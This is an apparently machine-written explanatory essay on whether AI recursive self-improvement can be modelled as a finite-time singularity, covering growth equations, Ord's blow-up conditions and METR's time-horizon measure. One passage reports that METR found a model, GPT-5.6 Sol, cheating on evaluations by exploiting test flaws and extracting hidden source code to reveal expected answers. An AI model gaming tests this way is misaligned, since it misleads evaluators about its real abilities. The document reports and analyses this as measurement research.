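# Can an AI singularity be modelled as an asymptote, and what would a limit mean for human and machine knowledge?

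## What does it mean to call the singularity an asymptote?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast, or gets so far beyond human ability, that human affairs cannot continue as they have. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer, as 1/x does at x = 0. Some writers take the name literally and draw AI capability as a curve with a vertical asymptote, rising without bound as a certain date approaches. Others expect the curve to flatten towards a horizontal asymptote, a level it never passes.

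An asymptote is a straight line that a curve gets closer and closer to as one or both of the curve's coordinates go to infinity. On a graph with time along the bottom and capability up the side, a curve with a vertical asymptote at some future date, say 2040, climbs more and more steeply as that date approaches and passes every finite level of capability before then. A curve with a horizontal asymptote rises towards a fixed level of capability, or ceiling, gaining less each year and never passing it.

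The sketch's vertical axis is hard to define because intelligence has no agreed unit. Each modeller has to choose a measure of capability, usually written A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the most extreme kinds of AI growth, notes that in recent models A often stands for something easier to measure than intelligence, such as how efficiently an AI system uses computing power.

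### Three growth curves

In exponential growth, the rate of change is proportional to the size already reached:

dA/dt = kA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A is changing and k is a constant. Such a quantity doubles in a fixed time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every five years, it passes 1,000 after fifty years. That is a lot of growth, but the quantity is finite on every date, however distant, so there is nowhere to put the upright line. (An exponential does have a horizontal asymptote, but only in the past: traced backwards, it flattens towards zero.)

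An exponential curve has no special moment either. Its "knee", where it seems to turn sharply upward, moves whenever someone redraws the graph on a different scale. The curve above doubles every five years, so shifting it by five years gives the same curve in units twice as large. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and also described it as part of one exponential with no single tipping point. If it is part of such a curve, there is no mathematical reason to date it to that July rather than another.

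Hyperbolic growth does have a special moment. Take the curve

A = 10/(10 − t)

with t in years. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... never adds up to more than ten. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before year ten. The equation behind the curve is dA/dt = A²/10, so doubling A makes it grow four times as fast, where in an exponential it would grow only twice as fast.

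Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity and write its date as t*. At t* the formula divides by zero, so the model describes nothing from that date onward and does not predict an infinitely capable machine. Depending on how the feedback works, some curves that aren't hyperbolic also outgrow every exponential but stay finite at every date.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, is an exponential with a brake:

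dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Suppose the ceiling, K, is 100. It reduces the proportional growth rate by one per cent when A is 1, by half when A is 50, and by nine tenths when A is 90. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, called the inflexion point, and flattens from there on. Between A = 1 and A = 5, the proportional growth rate falls by only about four per cent, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data would mistake that stretch for a pure exponential.

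### How the word came to AI

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Ulam's (1958) obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Later writers usually credit the word to von Neumann, but Ulam gives no date for the conversation, quotes nobody directly and does not make clear who chose the phrase. His sentence also doesn't mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, unlike the point where a hyperbola goes to infinity. Both men were mathematicians and knew the difference, but a remembered remark is weak evidence that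 the phrase was meant in this technical sense.

The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a mathematician then at Oxford, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also claimed, in his opening sentence, that human survival depends on building one early.

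Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, cases where they do none, and loops whose gains soon dwindle. There are already modest examples. AI systems have found more efficient ways to multiply matrices (an operation central to AI computing), and they help to write the code for new AI systems.

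Good's argument does not establish whether capability has an asymptote, or which kind. Even if every machine can design a better one, the outcome depends on how much better each machine is and how long each design takes. Good gave numbers for neither, so his premises fit all three of the following cases. If each improvement is half the size of the last, capability might run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and never reach 2. If each machine is twice as good as its parent and always takes a year to build, capability grows exponentially. If each machine is twice as good as its parent and takes half as long to build as its parent did, capability has a vertical asymptote.

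Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its present name. The *Singularity* page of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1983 magazine piece of his as the earliest use it has found, and quotes his recollection of first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) kept Good's idea of a runaway but emphasised foresight, describing the singularity as the point where our existing models must be discarded. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress speeded up, whereas he himself saw greater-than-human minds as the essence of the singularity. Despite the mathematical name, he called the runaway "exponential", which would give it no vertical asymptote, and Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found no quantitative model in the essay.

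The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the word, especially with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His curves are steeper than Vinge's phrase implies. In Sandberg's account, Kurzweil assumes that knowledge and technology drive each other while the computing resources behind them also grow exponentially, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. But in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out any faster growth because he thought infinite information was too unlikely. His curve therefore has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

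### Three claims under one name

Sandberg's survey of the literature lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". Three of them bear on asymptotes: growth may become infinite at a particular date, ability or knowledge may approach a ceiling, or people may be unable to predict what happens after some point. Writers often conflate these three, but any one can be true without the other two.

The economist Michael Kremer's model of human population is an example of infinite growth alone. In the model, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. His equations together make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which sends it to infinity at a definite date, t*. The model puts no ceiling on population, and anyone with the equation and a starting figure can calculate the population for any day before t*.

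Sandberg uses a logistic curve for the case in which the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, and each becomes harder to find as fewer remain. K is the sum of what is knowable. Knowledge grows explosively and then levels off, nothing becomes infinite, and the whole course is predictable from the equation. "The singularity" would then be the inflexion point, a historically brief passage from almost no technology to nearly all of it. D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit such a curve to the history of physics put the midpoint at 1925, which would mean that physics has already had its singularity.

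Foresight can be limited even when the quantity being forecast isn't growing. Hamacher, whose work Sandberg also describes, modelled a market in which price and quantity adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves, the market is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every round, a one per cent error becomes as large as the quantity itself within seven rounds, and measuring a hundred times more precisely extends the forecast by only about seven rounds. Meanwhile, the price can keep moving up and down within ordinary bounds, without growing indefinitely or approaching a limit.

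Rapid change requires none of the three. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. Sandberg distinguishes fast takeoffs from slow ones, and those of a single system or small group from those of the whole economy. He formalises a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. It starts so low that nobody notices, then crosses the narrow band between the least and most intelligent humans and keeps going. This feels like an explosion to onlookers, even though the growth is linear throughout. A tenfold speed-up would also be dramatic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it would bring a decade's progress every year without changing the underlying shape of the curve.

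### Trusting a model with an infinity in it

Hardly anyone defends the first claim literally. Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory posits an infinite amount of stored information in the last moments of a collapsing universe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also doubts that anyone now in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Modellers who write down a hyperbola generally think it will stop matching reality some time before t*. They disagree about how far it can be trusted until then.

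Some economists think an infinity disqualifies a model. Sandberg describes work that requires that knowledge neither become infinite at any future date nor have started from zero at any past date. Among curves where growth depends on some fixed power of existing knowledge, only the exponential meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that these requirements assume an equation must hold for all time. Physicists don't require that of their equations. Newton's law of gravitation gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but it still works very well for planets.

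Suppose the curve 10/(10 − t) describes AI well until A reaches 100, when something slows its growth. The model then gets a hundredfold rise right and fails only in the last tenth of a year before t*, so for most purposes it doesn't matter that A never becomes infinite. If growth slows when A reaches 4 instead, the model fails two and a half years before t*, and the dramatic rise it predicts never happens. In both cases A is 2 at year five, and the record up to then looks much the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* relies on the first possibility when it defends such models. It argues that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of capability. That is correct, but the defence depends mostly on whether the ceiling is that high.

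A curve can fit data for a long time and then stop fitting, as happened with world population. Several researchers fitted a hyperbola to its long history and reported a good match, with population becoming infinite at a definite date. Sandberg notes that actual population has diverged from the curve since about 1970.

Even so, the hyperbola was informative in one respect. It reaches infinity at a finite date, t*, so growth could not follow it forever. Sornette, a physicist who fitted related curves to population and economic output, interpreted any such date as a sign of an approaching change of regime. On that reading, something the equation leaves out must take over before t*, but the equation cannot be used to predict whether growth will then reach a ceiling or continue in a slower form.

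## When does self-improvement reach infinity in finite time?

The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) belongs to a family of curves in which the speed of improvement depends on capability raised to some power:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the speed of improvement, and the feedback exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p, which is only about 1.4 if p is one half. Many recent models of recursive self-improvement reduce to this equation. In these models, capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if p is above 1.

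### Solving the equation

Collecting everything that involves A on one side gives dA/A^p = k dt. Adding up both sides from a starting level A₀ then gives, for any p except 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

If p is below 1, A grows as a power of time. Growth is quadratic when p is one half, linear when p is zero, and slower than linear when p is negative. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, but A eventually passes every level. Diminishing returns of this kind therefore never produce a ceiling, and a modeller who expects one has to add it separately.

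At p = 1 the equation gives the exponential A₀e^(kt), with its fixed doubling time.

If p is above 1, the left-hand side is one divided by a power of A. The right-hand side now falls steadily and hits zero after a finite time. One divided by a power of A can only get to zero if A goes to infinity, so the moment when the right-hand side vanishes is the blow-up date:

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

If p = 2, k = 0.1 a year and A = 1 at the start, the formula gives t* = 10 years and the solution is A = 10/(10 − t). Capability is 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99.

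Starting at A = 2 instead moves the date to year 5, because the first curve takes five years to reach 2 and the new one begins there. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint that treats the AI singularity as a tipping point, calls this a "movable" singularity, the mathematicians' term for one whose date depends on the starting value as well as the equation. How far the date moves depends on p. With p = 1.1 and the same k, doubling the starting value only brings the date forward from year 100 to about year 93.

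Small differences in p matter a great deal in the end and hardly at all at first. With k = 0.1 a year and a start at 1, the model gives:

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote these exponents in the form (n + 1)/n. With k and the starting value both set to 1, the blow-up date is t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a date of 1, and an exponent of 1.01 gives 100. As n grows, the curve approaches an ordinary exponential and the blow-up date increases without limit.

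Real progress will not follow a power law exactly, but *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that capability still reaches infinity in finite time if its growth never drops below kA^p for some p above 1. Capability then stays on or above the hyperbola, so it must reach infinity no later than t*. If growth never exceeds some fixed multiple of A, capability stays finite at all times.

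### Where the exponent comes from

The simplest argument for p = 2 is that the AI takes over the work of its engineers. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) starts from dA/dt = kIA, where I is the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. While people do it, I is constant and A grows exponentially. Once A exceeds I, it makes sense to give the job to the AI. A then replaces I, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA².

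To estimate when this would happen, Kendiukhov uses processor performance for A and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that a human brain has a hundred times the computing power of a leading supercomputer of the time. Machines then take about ten years to catch up and only another 2.2 to reach infinity. Each extra factor of ten in the brain's estimated computing power adds only five years. The estimates he cites range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and even the highest would only move the date from about 12 years away to about 42.

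The exponent matters much more, and it can't be estimated from the trend before the crossing. If growth is equally fast at the crossing but p is 1.1 afterwards, getting from there to infinity takes about 22 years instead of 2.2. If p is 1, growth never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov concedes that the existing trend is compatible with any of these functions, and he offers the twelve years as an illustration.

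Moravec (1999) had already derived the same hyperbola in a different way in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each addition to "world knowledge" multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer speed. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed V, then dV/dt = V². Sandberg also describes a version in which people and computers both add knowledge. Its curve follows Moore's law at first and bends smoothly into the hyperbola. Solving it shows that speed becomes infinite exactly one ordinary doubling time after the computers' contribution equals the people's, or 18 months later if speed used to double every 18 months.

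All of these models take for granted that research gets no harder as it proceeds, and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Economists usually assume neither. In 1995 Charles Jones introduced what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, with the central equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers raises total output by only about 41 per cent. The exponent β, which is positive, allows for people finding the easy ideas first. If β is one half, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same team increases it at only half the original percentage rate. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential progress. Jones attributed the steady exponential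 growth of technology to growth in the population that produces it.

AI changes this by making the researchers themselves a product of the research. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, goes through the step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into useful work, and C the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = CA. Substituting that into Jones's equation gives

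dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the power-law model with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. Kendiukhov and Moravec's p = 2 corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that research effort is never duplicated and easy ideas never run out. Any realistic values put p below 2. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2, and the blow-up date in the worked example moves from year 10 to year 50.

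Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the exponent p, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Confusing the two is easy to miss because they pass 1 together, but elsewhere they differ. In the example just given, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Mistaking 1.5 for the exponent would put the blow-up at year 20 instead of year 50.

This derivation avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that it describes only an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, in which the same kind of AI worker gets steadily cheaper to run. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also spend its research time making itself more intelligent. In his view, nobody has yet properly modelled that second kind of improvement.

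The assumption that C is fixed also matters. If better AI brings in more computing power, so that C grows as A^u, the exponent p becomes 1 + λ(1 + u) − β. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, p is 0.9 when compute is fixed and 1.1 when u is 0.5, as in the outer columns of the table above. If compute instead grows independently of A, for example because investors keep paying for it, it can speed up growth enormously, but the theorem of Jafari and colleagues implies that it cannot create a singularity when p is 1 or less. This is why Kurzweil's knowledge curve stays finite. Sandberg argues that the curve would have a singularity if knowledge had any positive effect on computing resources in Kurzweil's model.

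Jafari and colleagues propose capping electricity, cooling or bandwidth to rule out runaway growth. Their proof holds only if the gain from each unit of processing rises no more than proportionally with capability. This condition matters because in Jones's equation with AI labour, p can exceed 1 even with a fixed supply of compute, since the AI keeps getting more out of the same compute.

### A test for any kind of feedback

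Nothing says that the speed of improvement has to be a power of A. Let it be any function f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and the time to climb the whole way is the sum of all those steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date if the integral is finite, and none if it is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and Jafari and colleagues use the same integral under the name of the mathematician Osgood. The condition is equivalent to the doubling times adding up to a finite total, as they do for 10/(10 − t) but not for an exponential.

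The function f must also stay above zero at every level of capability, or growth stops at the first level where it doesn't. In the tipping-point preprint's model, for example, drag outweighs feedback at low levels of capability, so capability falls back unless something outside the system pushes it past a threshold, where runaway growth begins. The model also has a cubic braking term. Capability reaches infinity in finite time only if that term is exactly zero; otherwise it levels off. The preprint's variable was a temperature disturbance in earlier work and was not derived from AI engineering, so the example illustrates the mathematics but is not evidence about AI.

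The power law does not cover some functions that fall between the exponential and the hyperbola. One example is f(A) proportional to A log A. The proportional growth rate then rises with the number of doublings already completed, so the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, although very slowly, so the integral is infinite. With a suitable constant, a quantity that obeys this rule is squared every year. If it starts at 10, it is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and more than a thousand digits long after ten. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date.

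The boundary is very fine. A growth rate of A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential with no singularity, while A(log A)² and even A^1.001 each produce one. Real growth could still fall in the narrow range that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Kurzweil argued that a network of n people is worth about log n to each of them, or n log n in total. Ord suggests the same form for a population of AI researchers who each benefit a little from the others' work. He also thinks that duplication or the depletion of easy ideas would easily push growth out of this range, and if continuous equations settled the question, the case would be little more than a curiosity.

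### Why the length of each round matters

In a differential equation, every tiny gain in capability speeds up research at once. But in practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term epidemiologists use for the interval between one infection and those it causes.

If the rule in the worked example is applied once a year instead of continuously, the curve has no vertical asymptote. Each year A gains 0.1A². Starting from 1, it reaches 1.8 at year 5 and 4.3 at year 9. At year 10, when the continuous version is infinite, it is 6.1. It passes 100 in year 14 and 10,000 in year 15, and by year 16 it is above 26 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but even a stronger feedback rule could not produce an asymptote with yearly steps, because by any given date there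 have been a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount.

A singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA for the gain in each. Ord proves that capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if two things are true:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite;
- the gains add up to more than any finite amount.

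The proof is short. If the round lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds that sum. If the round lengths have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and together they raise A above every level.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps. Generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum is infinite. Times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough.

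A loop that fails one condition has no singularity, however well it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, to which months are added here as the unit of time. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after just over two months, yet the loop has no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. A gains only about 13 in the first year, but the loop reaches a singularity about eight years and five months after it starts. Whether a curve has a vertical asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how soon its growth would cause trouble.

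Doubling time is also a poor guide, but in the opposite direction, because it can suggest a singularity where there is none. A loop that squares A once a year takes it from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, the same yearly figures as in the A log A example. Its doubling time halves every year and tends to zero, but it has no singularity because each round still takes a year.

The delay prevents capability from reaching infinity in finite time even if growth is continuous rather than in sudden steps. Ord also considers a continuous model in which the speed of improvement today depends on capability a fixed time ago, say six months. Over any six-month stretch, the past capability that drives growth is already set and finite, so capability can rise by only a finite amount. The same is true of each six-month stretch that follows.

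### Solomonoff's four years

The best-known series of shrinking rounds is about forty years old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected self-improving AI to arrive some time between 1991 and 2045. In the toy model of his that Ord describes, AI supplies the labour that keeps Moore's law going, and A is computing speed. Each doubling of A also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so they need half as long to bring about the next. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the total is

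24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 48 months

Both of Ord's conditions hold, and computing speed is infinite at month 48.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, because a chip factory or a training run needs at least that long. The first five rounds take as long as before. The sixth would have taken three quarters of a month, but it now takes a whole month, as does every later round.

| Month | No floor | Floor of one month |
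|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 |
| 60 | no value | 262,144 |

The two histories are identical for nearly 47 months. At month 48, computing speed is 64 times its starting value, and from then on it doubles every month. This growth is exponential and has no vertical asymptote, but it multiplies computing speed by 4,096 every year, whereas a single doubling used to take two years. If the floor were one day instead of one month, computing speed would be about 2,000 times its starting value at month 48 and would then double every day.

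According to Ord, Moravec worked out how quickly the machines have to speed up for the series to converge, and found that their speed doesn't need to double each time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of about 39 months. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite. People living through that second case would still see rapid progress, because the machines would get through a million rounds in 29 years.

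Sandberg describes a fuller model of Solomonoff's that includes money. People spend a constant amount each year on AI researchers, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. In the base case, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machine labour equal to the entire human community, the model reaches infinity in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. But the equations are continuous, so the price of computing responds immediately to every added researcher. A minimum length for each round would remove this infinity too.

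### How low could the floor be?

The loops that might contribute to self-improvement differ in length. In Ord's examples, inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and improving the software scaffold around a model takes seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold without changing the model inside will probably soon run out of improvements. So Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time of the whole process arbitrarily close to zero.

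He thinks progress could still be fast. In the course he considers plausible, AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than at first. Eventually capability nears some ceiling and flattens out, so the later course as a whole is an S-curve.

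The argument for a floor is strong, because every loop contains some step, such as making a wafer or running an experiment, that takes a minimum amount of time. The argument for a second exponential is weaker, because it assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor, which the floor by itself doesn't imply. If easy ideas run out, the factor shrinks and growth drops below an exponential. If more capable AI gets more done in each round, as in Jones's equation with p above 1, the factor rises and growth stays super-exponential even though the rounds no longer get shorter. The yearly version of the worked example behaves this way. Ord allows for other patterns of gain, and his phases are best read as one plausible course among several.

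### What continuous models still get right

When rounds take time, the condition p > 1 still separates growth that eventually becomes faster than any exponential from growth that does not, as long as the power law holds. However, it no longer guarantees a vertical asymptote. Estimates of the returns ratio are therefore still useful, although data from a limited range of capability can't establish what happens beyond that range.

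A continuous model can also be roughly right about when a change happens but wrong about its size. If the doubling time in Solomonoff's series can't fall below one month, nothing becomes infinite at month 48, but growth has sped up from doubling every two years to doubling every month by about then. The date is less reliable when the rounds are long from the beginning. With yearly rounds, the worked example passes 1,000 about five years after the continuous model reaches infinity.

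The continuous equation is a good approximation while the doubling time is much longer than one round of self-improvement, and it fails when the two become similar. On the curve 10/(10 − t), doubling from a level A takes 5/A years, so the equation fails at a capability of about 5 if rounds take a year, about 60 if they take a month, and about 1,800 if they take a day.

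## Can a measure go to infinity while ability stays finite?

Suppose A in the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t) is the number of tasks an AI attempts for each one it fails, with t in years. At the start A is 1, so the AI fails every task. By year 5 it fails one task in two, by year 9 one in ten, and by year 9.9 one in a hundred. The share of tasks it gets right is 1 − 1/A, or t/10, which rises in a straight line from zero to 100 per cent over the ten years. At year 10, A is infinite because the AI no longer fails any of these tasks.

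*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a similar example using mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he used. The infinity at the centre, however, remains in any coordinates.

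### METR's time horizon

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, behaves much like a mean time between failures. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a collection, mostly software tasks. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. An agent with a ten-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert ten hours, however long the agent itself works on them.

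But why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task struggle with a sixteen-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents run a constant risk of failing in each minute of human work. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and H works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The second column below applies this formula to a one-hour task. The third uses a variant, explained shortly, in which the risk falls as the task goes on.

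| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task, constant risk | Success on a one-hour task, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An infinite horizon gives 100 per cent in both columns.

Ord found that the constant-risk curve fitted METR's original 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The curve was a worse fit for the people who attempted METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under constant risk implies 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate at twelve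 hours was still above 20%. Ord called his results suggestive and said nobody knew whether they would hold for other tasks.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the risk change during a task. The formula becomes 0.5^((t/H)^k), and the risk falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, the value used for the third column. For humans, k was about 0.37. The difference matters most when users need high reliability. If the 50% horizon is 100 hours, the 99% horizon is nearly an hour and a half under constant risk, but about five minutes if k is 0.6. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, so Ord regards such figures as deeply uncertain.

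It is also uncertain whether risk falls within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten, with constant risk in each. An agent then succeeds at about 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, this would imply a success rate under 4 per cent at ten hours, but the actual rate is 25 per cent, nearly all from the easier group. The average curve looks as if risk falls, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those METR and Hamilton fit can never rule out rising risk within tasks. They cannot rule out constant risk either, unless they fall so steeply that only rising risk would fit.

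Zhao's remedy is to measure how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. Analysing METR's public data this way gives no evidence of falling risk. For the five strongest models in the first data release, it suggests rising risk, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the second release, that pattern disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. Even if the risk does rise, that could just be because human time understates how hard long tasks are for an AI.

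This dispute affects how fast reliability improves as the horizon grows, but not its limit. For any fixed k above zero, the chance of success on a task of a given length approaches 100 per cent as the horizon goes to infinity.

### How far the horizon can be measured

METR's tasks are too short to measure a time horizon that approaches infinity. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's notes on the revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), list 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The longest still took about 16 hours, and METR warned against using the suite to estimate anything beyond that.

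METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says the update adds tasks that should take people far longer. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and errors in human times cause errors in the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed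 by less than a tenth.

Cheating can also make the measured horizon unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup, and the horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs that involved cheating. A longer task collection would not solve this, because a model that found a universal way to cheat could have a very long measured horizon without being able to do the work.

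### Letting the horizon become infinite

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew on a timelines forecast by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. One of the forecast's methods extrapolated METR's horizon until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. Some of its simulations kept the doubling time fixed. In others, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total is

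4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.916 + ... = 4/0.1 = 40 months

and the horizon is infinite at month 40. With doublings that shrink by 5 per cent the date is month 80, and with 15 per cent it is about month 27.

The formula for the 10 per cent version is H₀/(1 − t/40)^6.58, where H₀ is the starting horizon and t is in months. The feedback equation gives the same curve when p is about 1.15. Only the shape is the same, because the calculation simply assumes that the trend's doubling times shrink and includes no feedback from AI to research.

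The table follows a horizon that starts at one hour, using Ord's constant risk to turn it into chances of success.

| Month | 50% horizon in hours | Success on a one-hour task | Success on a 1,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 6.6 | 90% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 96 | 99.3% | 0.07% |
| 26 | 1,000 | 99.93% | 50% |
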